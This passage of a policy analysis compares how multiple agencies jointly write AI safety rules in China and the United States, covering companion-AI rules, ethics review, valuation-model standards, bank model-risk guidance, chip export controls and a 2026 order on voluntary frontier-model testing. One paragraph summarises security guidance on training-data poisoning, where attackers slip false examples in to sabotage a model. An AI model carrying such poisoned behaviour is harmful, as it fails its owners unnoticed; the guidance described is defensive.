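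Most of the other published objections also match a change in the final text. Geopolitechs complained that "emotional interaction" had no clear boundary, and the final text narrowed the definition. It pointed out that a parent might want a teenager's chats deleted when the teenager doesn't, and the final text removed the parent's right to demand deletion. It also doubted that companies could apply a requirement for training data to reflect "excellent traditional Chinese culture". The final text dropped that phrase but kept the requirement that data conform to socialist core values, which Jeffrey Ding of ChinAI had expected the CAC to weaken.

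So outside criticism could explain nearly all the large cuts, even if neither the NDRC nor the industry ministry pushed for them. But the industry ministry seems to have been involved before the draft came out. Li Qiangzhi, of a research institute under that ministry, wrote an official commentary accompanying the draft and quoted the State Council's call to develop companion apps. Some of what the ministry wanted may therefore already have been in the CAC's text.

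Other changes are harder to credit to companies, which had no reason to ask for the added fines. Where no other law sets a penalty, the final rule allows fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases or a refusal to comply, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum at about $30,000. In 2023, the agencies instead removed the fines from the generative AI rule. The NDRC signed both rules, so its signature doesn't predict whether penalties are added or removed.

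The division of powers changed in the same way as in 2023. The CAC's draft mentioned unnamed "relevant departments". The final text names the development and reform, industry, police, market regulation, and press and publication authorities as supervisors, each within its own field. It also requires provincial CAC offices to share companies' safety assessments with other departments. The press regulator is listed although it didn't sign the rule, as in the generative AI rule.

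The CAC cited the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress in its own companion draft, and the five-agency text no longer names the law. The CAC evidently doesn't need the science ministry's prompting to cite it, which weakens Zhang's argument that the citation in that earlier rule was a sign of the ministry's influence.

Some safety wording also disappeared without much public discussion. The draft's principles included preventing "abuse and loss of control", which the final text replaces with a general statement that AI should do good. That phrase created no duty, so losing the requirement to report major safety risks to the authorities matters more. A regulator that doesn't hear about a danger at one company can't warn the others. The draft also required companies to build in safety measures at the design stage. The final rule's obligations begin at deployment, which is fairly late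 because the product's appeal comes from a personality shaped during design.

### Did unopposed duties survive best?

The rules on political content fit the earlier prediction that unopposed duties survive almost intact. The list of forbidden material grew longer, but the bans now apply only to companies, while the draft also covered users. The ban on virtual partners for minors also fits the prediction.

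The suicide clause fits the prediction less well. None of the five agencies is likely to oppose suicide prevention, yet the specific duty was weakened. Agencies can share an aim and still disagree about how much companies should pay for it, and keeping staff ready to take over conversations at any hour would be expensive for a service with millions of users. The prediction therefore works better for particular duties than for general aims.

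Cost alone doesn't explain the outcome either. Banning virtual partners for minors loses companies a group of customers, and checking ages is expensive, but both requirements are in the final rule. The difference may be political. China has restricted children's gaming for years, and Singer and Sheehan describe the companion rule as extending that approach to AI. Officials would have found it hard to defend teenagers' access to virtual partners.

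The co-authors' missions explain less than one might expect. The education ministry, which signed the generative AI rule, did not sign this one. Neither did the health ministry or the civil affairs ministry, which is responsible for care of the elderly. The final rule still protected children better in some respects than the first draft did, probably because the CAC itself is in charge of protecting minors online. No signatory had a similar responsibility for the elderly. This is consistent with Biber's argument that agencies neglect aims outside their main job, although the state's wish to expand elderly companionship would have produced the same result.

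None of the five agencies published its objections, so whether a clause was "unopposed" has to be inferred from what each agency normally does. This weakens the whole test, because it would be easy to conclude that nobody opposed a clause just because it survived.

### Ethics review, drafted by a promotion agency

The industry ministry led the rule on AI ethics review, with the cyberspace authorities among the other participants, which reverses the usual arrangement. The rule requires universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee review certain AI projects before they begin.

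The harms it covers are broader than in the CAC's rules. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, reviewers must consider whether a project is fair, protects privacy, explains itself adequately and leaves records that allow someone to be held responsible. They also ask whether the system can cope with extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its operation. The committee decides within 30 days, can reject a project, and can later suspend it if the risks change. Three kinds of project need a further review by outside experts:

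- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- systems able to influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or health

Sources give different dates for when the rule was issued, which matters legally because Article 37 puts it into force on that day. Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* and Latham & Watkins give 20 March 2026. AI Safety in China and 段 and colleagues give 2 April. Geopolitechs gives 3 April, the day Xinhua reported the ministry's announcement in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Most likely, the ten bodies adopted the text on 20 March, the ministry published it on 2 April, and Xinhua reported it a day later. If so, the rule formally took effect on 20 March, but companies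 could hardly have complied until it was published.

The companion rule is an order in the CAC's numbered series, but the industry ministry also gave this rule a different legal form by issuing it as a notice (No. 75 of 2026, reproduced by GMT8 Press). Chinese law doesn't allow documents of that rank to create their own penalties, so Article 32 refers to those in statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law. A company that skips its ethics review may therefore face no fine unless it has also broken one of those statutes.

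AI Safety in China found the final text largely in line with the draft. One of the two differences it noted concerns ethics committees. The draft told organisations to set them up "where conditions permit", and the final version dropped those words, so a company can no longer use a lack of money or staff as an excuse. Under Article 12, however, an organisation with no committee, or an inadequate one, can send its project to an outside service centre. The stricter wording therefore does more to ensure that somebody reviews the project than that every developer builds its own expertise.

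The other difference is that the final text makes clear those service centres may carry out the additional expert review of high-risk projects as well as the first review, but not both for the same project. The permission makes compliance easier, and the limit prevents a centre from checking its own work.

Ten agencies negotiated a safety rule and barely weakened it in public. This fits the earlier worked example if the most reluctant agency wrote the draft, and the industry ministry's draft looks mild in several ways. It contained the escape clause about conditions, and the final rule devotes a chapter to services and promotion before the duties. A guide to the rule in the newspaper 中国电子报 presents lower compliance costs as one of that chapter's aims. In May the ministry began testing the system in provinces with national pilot zones for the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *China launches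 pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

Article 26 also lets projects skip the expert review if they already need registration, filing or approval under the rules on generative AI, deep synthesis or recommendation algorithms, and ethics is part of that process. 段 and colleagues give the example of a companion app that has completed its safety assessment and filing. This saves companies from doing similar work twice and leaves the CAC in control of the products it already regulates. It could also mean that officials used to checking for forbidden content end up judging whether an app is bad for its users' mental health.

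The ethics review rule is milder in its enforcement than in its scope. It applies to research and development before any product exists, whereas the generative AI rule exempts research that doesn't provide a service to the public. It is also the only one of the six rules that requires a review of human control over AI systems in general. A promotion agency can apparently accept a wide range of safety aims if an organisation's own committee judges most projects and the penalties come from elsewhere.

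It is doubtful that the lead drafter's identity explains this, for two reasons. First, much of the system came from a general 2023 measure on ethics in science, which already relied on internal committees and included expert review for risky AI projects. Second, the draft was joint from the beginning. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, CSET's translation of the draft, lists the office of the Party's cyberspace commission (the CAC's Party name) among the draft's authors. Much of the bargaining may therefore have happened before August 2025.

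### The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents. An agent with access to a bank account or a hospital's records can do damage that a chatbot can't, so the safety provisions cover what it does as well as what it writes.

Under China's AI agent guidelines, users must keep the final say and be able to see what an agent is doing, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The guidelines reject algorithms that addict or exploit people. They provide for mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls in high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety, and let low-risk fields regulate themselves. A national platform would give agents digital identities so that officials can trace them.

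The same document sets a goal of 70 percent adoption in major industries by 2027. It approves 19 uses, including smart manufacturing, scientific research, financial risk control and robotics, and encourages government bodies to buy agents. The 70 percent target came from the State Council's earlier "AI+" plan, where it covered AI agents and smart devices, and not from bargaining among the three agencies. The CAC was therefore working towards a growth target set from above.

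The guidelines probably don't bind companies directly, although the news report describes mandates and bans. It mentions no penalty for ignoring the guidelines, and the strictest requirements depend on standards, filing systems and recall procedures that the authorities would still have to set up. Meanwhile, existing rules still apply to agents, including the companion rule if an agent forms a lasting emotional relationship with its user.

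A ministry or province can be judged on whether it reaches the 70 percent adoption target. The reported safety provisions set no comparable target, such as a share of high-risk agents to be tested by 2027. A local official short of time would therefore have good reason to work on adoption first.

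## What happens when US regulators write AI rules together?

Most of the Chinese rules had at least one co-author with a stake in industrial growth, so it is hard to tell whether the number of authors or the presence of such a co-author softened a duty. Joint rules from US financial regulators are a better test of the number of authors alone. These regulators' main task is to protect depositors, borrowers or the banking system, and no agency that promotes industry signs their joint rules. The comparison with China is loose, because Congress dictates much of what these regulators write, and their rules address mispriced homes and unfair loans rather than forbidden speech.

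The clearest example of a joint AI rule in the United States covers automated valuation models, programs that estimate what a home is worth. Mortgage lenders use the estimate to decide how much to lend. A borrower may owe more than the home would sell for if the estimate is too high, or may not get the loan if it is too low.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required six agencies to set quality standards for the automated models that mortgage lenders use to value homes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks. The other three are the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The agencies published a proposal in June 2023 and a final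 rule in August 2024, 14 years after the act passed.

### The five quality factors

The Federal Register published *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* as a proposal in 2023 and as a final rule in 2024. Both versions require lenders, and companies that package mortgages into securities, to adopt policies and controls to ensure their models meet five standards.

| Harm | 2023 proposal | 2024 final rule | Change |
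|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prices | Ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates | Same | Same |
| Tampering | Protect against the manipulation of data | Same | Same |
| Self-interested valuations | Avoid conflicts of interest | Seek to avoid conflicts of interest | Weakened on paper |
| Undetected errors | Require random sample testing and reviews | Same | Same |
| Discrimination | Comply with applicable nondiscrimination laws | Same | Same |

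The third factor now requires an effort to avoid conflicts of interest rather than requiring that they be avoided, which would normally count as weakening it. The change could matter, because a lender that earns a fee on every completed loan has a reason to prefer a model that values homes generously. But nobody seems to have bargained for it. The Dodd-Frank Act uses the phrase "seek to avoid", as did the proposal's opening summary. When two commenters pointed out that the proposed rule didn't match, the agencies replied that they had left out "seek to" by accident.

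The rule therefore kept more of its draft than the typical US rule in the study by Spangher and colleagues. This is only weak evidence that protective agencies preserve one another's duties, because Congress wrote the first four factors and the agencies could not drop them. The fifth factor is a better test because the agencies could have dropped it.

### The factor on discrimination

Congress allowed the agencies to add any other factor they thought appropriate, and they added a fifth, on compliance with nondiscrimination laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act already prohibited discriminatory valuations. The fifth factor separately requires lenders to have policies and controls for complying with those laws, so a lender without them could break the rule even if nobody had proved that a borrower suffered discrimination.

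Commenters disagreed about whether models reduce bias or spread it. Some argued that a model has no information about the borrower's race and should be fairer than a human appraiser. Others replied that models are trained on data that reflect historical prejudice. The agencies accepted that models could reduce human bias, but they worried that a single biased model could do widespread harm because it would be used to value so many homes.

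Lenders also objected that compliance would be impractical for small banks and credit unions, which make too few loans for a statistical test to detect bias and often buy their models from vendors that keep the data and methods secret. Some commenters predicted that small lenders would stop using the models, which could make mortgages harder to get in rural areas. Several wanted the duty to fall on the vendors instead. The agencies answered that the statute applies to lenders and issuers of mortgage securities, and that lenders could work with their vendors to comply. They adopted the factor as proposed.

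So a duty that Congress had not required and part of the industry opposed survived a negotiation among six agencies. The veto-player account would predict this, since none of the six had a mission that clearly conflicted with the duty. But President Biden had made bias in home appraisals a priority, so an agency with doubts had a political reason to keep quiet. The final rule answers the public's objections at length but does not mention any that the agencies may have raised with one another.

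### How much lenders can decide for themselves

The rule does not set a minimum accuracy, a minimum sample size or a method of testing for bias. Each lender chooses controls that suit its size and the risk of its transactions. A few commenters wanted fixed testing standards, and one argued that borrowers deserve the same protection from a small lender as from a large one. The agencies refused, saying detailed requirements would raise costs and soon be out of date.

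The rule also exempts several uses of the models from the five standards. Lenders may use them to monitor existing loans or review a finished valuation, and licensed appraisers may use them when preparing an appraisal. Some commenters wanted the review exemption removed because a review can reveal a discriminatory valuation.

The proposal already contained all of this discretion. CFPB's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* accurately describes the final rule as "substantially similar" to the proposal. If any agency wanted a stricter rule, it had probably conceded the point before the agencies issued the proposal in June 2023.

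Involving many regulators helped with coverage. For example, the NCUA has no power to supervise companies that credit unions own, but the statute lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the CFPB and state attorneys general enforce the standards against those companies.

### The valuation rule in 2026

FHFA's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024) lists the rule as final, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. But the fifth factor requires compliance only with "applicable" nondiscrimination laws, so the factor's strength depends on how regulators read those laws.

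That reading had already narrowed by the time the rule took effect. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In July the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for it. Disparate impact is the kind of discrimination a valuation model is most likely to cause, because a model that doesn't use a borrower's race can still undervalue homes in Black neighbourhoods.

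The joint rule has still lasted longer than one that the FHFA wrote alone, a fair-lending regulation that the agency repealed in February 2026 (Federal Register, *Fair Lending, Fair Housing, and Equitable Housing Finance Plans*, 2026). This is consistent with the idea that joint authorship makes a rule harder to remove, but the joint rule may have lasted just because Congress ordered the agencies to regulate valuation models. And since each agency has its own copy of the joint rule, the FHFA could propose to delete the fifth factor from its copy without waiting for the other five.

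The agencies also defended the rule's lack of detail by pointing to their existing guidance on model risk, which they called comprehensive. The three banking regulators withdrew that guidance six and a half months after the rule took effect.

### Model-risk guidance from 2011 to 2026

Model risk is the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The OCC and the Federal Reserve jointly issued guidance on it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted the same text in 2017 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). Banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

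On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text keeps some of the central ideas. Banks should still test models before using them, monitor how they perform and let independent experts challenge them. But it covers less than the old guidance:

- The 2011 text defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that turns data into quantitative estimates. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules.
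- The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks are mostly outside it unless they have significant exposure to model risk. These include many of the lenders that said they lacked the expertise to check a valuation model.
- A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to decide for themselves what controls such systems need. Other kinds of AI, including most valuation models, remain within its scope.

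The exclusion of generative AI may have reduced coverage less than it seems to. A bank could already have argued that the 2011 definition didn't cover chatbots, because they produce text rather than numerical estimates. The new footnote makes clear that they aren't covered.

The 2026 guidance isn't binding, and the regulators promise that a bank's failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" (an examiner's formal finding that something is wrong). They can still act if poor control of models breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe practice. The promise changes the tone more than the law, because the 2011 guidance did not have the force of law either, and the regulators had already adopted a general policy in 2021 against criticising banks merely for departing from guidance.

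The FDIC's letter to banks, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), states that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The joint text makes this promise without the word "alone", which suggests that the FDIC could still count non-compliance against a bank that has other problems. The FDIC may have meant nothing by the added word, but agencies can sign the same sentence and then explain it to their own banks in different ways.

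Three agencies with protective mandates narrowed a text that they had written or adopted themselves. This is the strongest evidence in the US cases that rules can be diluted without a promotion agency. The three agencies cite 15 years of experience, feedback from the industry and advances in modelling. A change of president had brought in new leaders who favoured lighter regulation, which probably mattered more than any bargaining among the agencies.

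### One regulator fills part of the gap

In April, the three regulators said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In June, the Daily Record (2026) still described the request as a plan and noted that such a request imposes no new rules.

On 4 November the OCC then issued a bulletin on its own, *Super Intelligence* (2026), announcing a framework for examiners who assess banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", but the term does not imply that the systems surpass humans. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents, which the joint guidance leaves out.

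The framework, which the OCC (2026) prepared with the help of AI, ties the strength of a bank's controls to the damage an error could do. A simple program that can move customers' money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Riskier uses may call for tighter limits on what an agent can do, more direct human oversight and more independent testing.

The word "may" is important, however, because the OCC's framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes. The framework also applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, so a similar bank under the Federal Reserve or the FDIC has no equivalent.

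The OCC's framework is a useful comparison because the OCC was one of the three joint authors and wrote its own framework in the same year, under the same administration. Working alone, it covered systems that the joint text left out, but it did not impose firmer duties. Joint authorship may therefore have limited the subjects the regulators could agree on, while the politics of the time may have kept the duties in both texts weak. Alternatively, the OCC may have covered more systems because it had six more months to think about a fast-moving technology.

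The framework also makes it harder to call the OCC purely protective, because in it the OCC supports "reasonable adoption" of AI, in line with the executive order, and praises its potential to lower costs and expand access to financial services. A president can apparently get the case for growth into a safety document without having a promotion agency sign it.

But officials outside the agencies are now pressing for stricter oversight. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to regulate AI agents in finance more closely. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Regulators may also be doing more in private than their guidance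 suggests. In *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) cite six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

### The 2023 statement on bias

Agencies can agree on a joint text most easily when it creates no new duties. On 25 April 2023, officials from the FTC, the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission issued a statement on discrimination by automated systems. They warned that software used in lending, housing and hiring could "automate unlawful discrimination", according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). They said the causes included flawed training data and models too opaque for anyone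 to check, according to Mayer Brown's *US FTC, DOJ, EEOC, and CFPB Release Joint Statement on AI, Discrimination* (2023).

The statement's main legal point was that existing laws apply to automated systems. Each agency promised to enforce its own laws, so none had to give anything up to sign. Five Cabinet departments joined a similar pledge in April 2024.

An agency's promise to enforce the law lasts only while its leaders intend to keep it. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC, DOJ, CFPB and EEOC Release Joint Statement on Enforcement* names the four officials who issued the statement: Rohit Chopra, Kristen Clarke, Charlotte Burrows and Lina Khan. All four had left their agencies or lost their posts by early February 2025. The order on disparate impact followed in April and undercut much of what they had promised. Digital Policy Alert still lists the statement as adopted and records no later event,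 but the promise could lapse without a repeal. The laws the statement cited remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under several of them.

### Security guidance and government purchasing

Security agencies also publish joint advice on AI, often with foreign partners. In May 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from. The guidance addresses the risk that an attacker will sabotage a model by slipping false examples into its training data, which can make the model fail in ways its owner doesn't notice. The agencies recommended tracking where data comes from and using digital signatures to detect tampering.

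In December 2025, CISA, the NSA and a group of foreign partners published principles for using AI in the systems that run power plants, waterworks and factories. They advised operators to keep humans responsible for oversight and to make sure equipment can fail safely if the AI goes wrong.

These texts are specific and have no obvious concessions to industry, but they are a poor test of how joint authorship affects safety content. Companies can ignore them, so an agency that cares about costs has little reason to object. The agencies also published no drafts for public comment, so there is nothing to compare with the final versions.

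Government purchasing could give such advice more force, because a company that wants a federal contract has to accept its terms. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA jointly issue the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal contracts. By the end of 2025 they had not used it to set safety duties specifically for AI. Instead, the White House budget office had set the main requirements in memos to agencies. In an April 2025 memo, it told agencies to write contracts that stop suppliers from training commercial AI on non-public government data without permission. A memo is quicker to issue than a regulation that three agencies must agree on, but a later administration can withdraw it just as quickly.

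## Who prevails in Washington when AI policy sets commerce against security?

Financial regulators mostly share a protective mission, so their joint rules are weak evidence of how agencies bargain when promoting commerce conflicts with security. Export control decisions involve both aims. The US Commerce Department exists mainly to help American business, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether companies may sell sensitive technology abroad, including advanced AI chips. The State, Defense and Energy departments share in those decisions. The agencies are trying to stop rivals, above all China, from using American technology for weapons, spying or cyberattacks.

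### How four departments decide on one licence

President Clinton created the procedure in 1995 with Executive Order 12981 (*Administration of Export Controls*, Federal Register, 1995). A company applies to Commerce for an export license, and Commerce has nine days to check the application and refer it to the other departments. State, Defense and Energy may each review any application, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. (The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was also a reviewer until it merged into the State Department in 1999.) If the departments disagree, the dispute can go through three committees to the President.

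| Level | Members | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from each department, with a chair whom Commerce appoints | The chair alone | 14 days |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, with Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days |
| Export Administration Review Board | Department heads, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days |
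| President | | The President | None stated |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA attend all three committees without a vote. A department that loses has five days to appeal to the next level. The steps add up to 90 days, the order's limit for settling an application or sending it to the President.

Commerce has the most power on the lowest committee, where its own appointee decides and the decision stands unless another department appeals. On the two higher committees, Commerce has one vote and the other departments can outvote it. The 1995 text has no rule for a tie, which became possible when the number of voting departments fell from five to four.

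The procedure slightly favours approval. Only a department that recommends denial must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. A department that does not respond within 30 days is treated as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must sign any appeal, so a security agency is unlikely to appeal every decision it opposes.

None of the four departments has even a formal veto, unlike the signatories of a Chinese joint rule. Each can vote and appeal, but the President makes the final decision.

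Executive Order 12981 covers individual licence applications. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs the rules on which exports need a licence, and it requires Commerce to consult the other three departments. The act also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments, so there is often no public draft to compare with the final rule.

### The diffusion framework

BIS published the Framework for AI Diffusion in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes stayed largely cut off. Every other country had a cap of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count towards the cap.

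A company could go beyond the caps if BIS approved its data centres. To qualify, it had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and report regularly to the bureau. These conditions were meant to stop theft and smuggling. A company from an allied country that wanted general approval also had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group.

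The framework also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It exempted weights that a developer had already published, since nobody can stop a foreign government from downloading those.

BIS issued the framework as an interim final rule, publishing the binding text before taking comments. The text did not record what State, Defense or Energy had asked for, so readers cannot tell from the published documents whether those departments tightened or loosened Commerce's first version.

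Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. Two days before then, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The department argued that the framework would have stifled American innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The protections for data-centre security and against the theft of weights were dropped along with the caps because they were in the same rule, although neither complaint was really about them. Combining several duties in one text can protect a contested one during negotiations, as in the earlier worked example, but it also lets a later government remove all of them at once.

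### Selling chips to China

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that the licences would be granted. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked the company for 20 percent of its revenue from the sales and settled for 15.

Trump went further in December 2025, announcing on social media that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China if the US government got 25 percent. BIS put this into a rule in January 2026. The bureau promised to judge each export application on its merits instead of presuming it would refuse, as it had before. The rule also required independent testing of the chips in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

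Public statements by Trump, Nvidia and BIS document this sequence. The positions of State, Defense and Energy are much harder to establish, because the committees that handle licences do not publish their votes. The testing requirement and the volume limit may have been concessions to the security departments, or Commerce may have added them itself. In either case, Trump had announced the decision to allow sales before BIS wrote the rule, so the departments could bargain only over conditions. They can still oppose a particular H200 licence, but their final appeal is to Trump, who approved the sales.

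Congress has since become more hostile. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the first week of December 2026 about chips allegedly diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December.

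### The 2026 order on frontier models

The argument in 2026 over frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, was about whether the government should test them before release and which part of the government should do it. The Commerce Department already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift among Trump administration officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. But *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (Bloomberg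 Government, 2026) reports that by 8 May unnamed sources were saying the draft order would not require government approval of models. No earlier draft containing compulsory testing has become public.

The evidence for a dispute over who would do the testing also rests on anonymous accounts. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that spy agencies and Commerce were at odds over control of model evaluation. On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and Commerce then deleted the details from its website. Both Görgen and The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* report the deletion, which is consistent with such a dispute, but neither establishes the reason for it.

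Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing hours before the ceremony. The draft leaked, and Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. On 2 June, Trump signed a revised version as Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The leak gives a rare chance to compare a White House draft with the final text.

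| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government access to a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners | Voluntary, up to 90 days | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Weakened |
| Danger that the tests address | Advanced cyber capabilities | Same | Same |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA | Same | Same |
| Who designs the tests and the access scheme | Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Same | Same |
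| Commerce's part in that design | The director of NIST is consulted | The Commerce Secretary is consulted, through the director of NIST | Raised in rank |
| Compulsory licensing of models | The order does not authorise it | Same | Same |

The other differences are editorial. The access window is now a third of its original length, though some in the industry had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR, a lobbying firm, considers the two versions substantially the same, while Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) stresses the shorter window. Both descriptions are fair, because sixty days could matter a great deal for finding and patching the software flaws that a new model can exploit, but a company can also decline to give the government any access.

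Both the draft and the final order let the NSA's director decide which models are covered, and NIST is not among the bodies the director must consult about it. Görgen is therefore wrong to write that the draft left this decision to civilian bodies and gave intelligence agencies only the testing. Naming the Commerce Secretary gave the department a more senior role in designing the scheme, but the security agencies and the Treasury kept control. However, Lawfare notes that the draft would have extended the testing that CAISI already did for Commerce, so the order did not necessarily sideline CAISI.

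### Why the window shrank

Trump explained the executive order's postponement to reporters by saying, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and added that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China. The rest of the account comes from unnamed sources, who say that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before the postponement. Sacks had left as White House AI adviser in March but still co-chaired a presidential advisory council. According to Gizmodo's summary of Politico's reporting, he argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, also gives Sacks and Zuckerberg a key role.

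Politico also reported that some chief executives could not get to Washington for the ceremony and planned to send deputies. That might explain a delay, but it doesn't explain why the window shrank from 90 days to 30.

Görgen describes the draft as a compromise between two camps. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross saw Mythos as a national security emergency, while Sacks and allied investors saw it as an asset that the government might damage. The reported split was therefore not simply between Commerce and the security agencies. The Treasury, an economic department, favored more oversight, and the people who apparently got the order changed ran no department.

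### Binding controls from the Commerce Department

Less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the government used the Commerce Department's export controls to impose a binding restriction on two models. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive to keep foreign nationals from using them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Commerce, whose mission is to promote business, had taken a much harsher step than anything in the order that the security agencies were carrying out.

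The reasons for the export controls on Anthropic's models are disputed. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). The Brennan Center raises the possibility that the government was punishing Anthropic for a feud with the Pentagon. The company had refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

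Whatever the motive, the episode made early access less voluntary in practice, because developers deciding whether to offer it to the government now knew that Commerce could force a model off the market within days. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had already called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Senator Bernie Sanders had criticised the same text for doing almost nothing to protect Americans. After June, Thierer's description seemed more accurate, although the order itself had not become any stricter.

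### From a voluntary framework to an accord with deadlines

In August, the agencies finished the testing framework that the order required, according to an official (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders could not check whether the agencies had narrowed the tests or what a company had to do to satisfy them.

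At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as one of its four leaders. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

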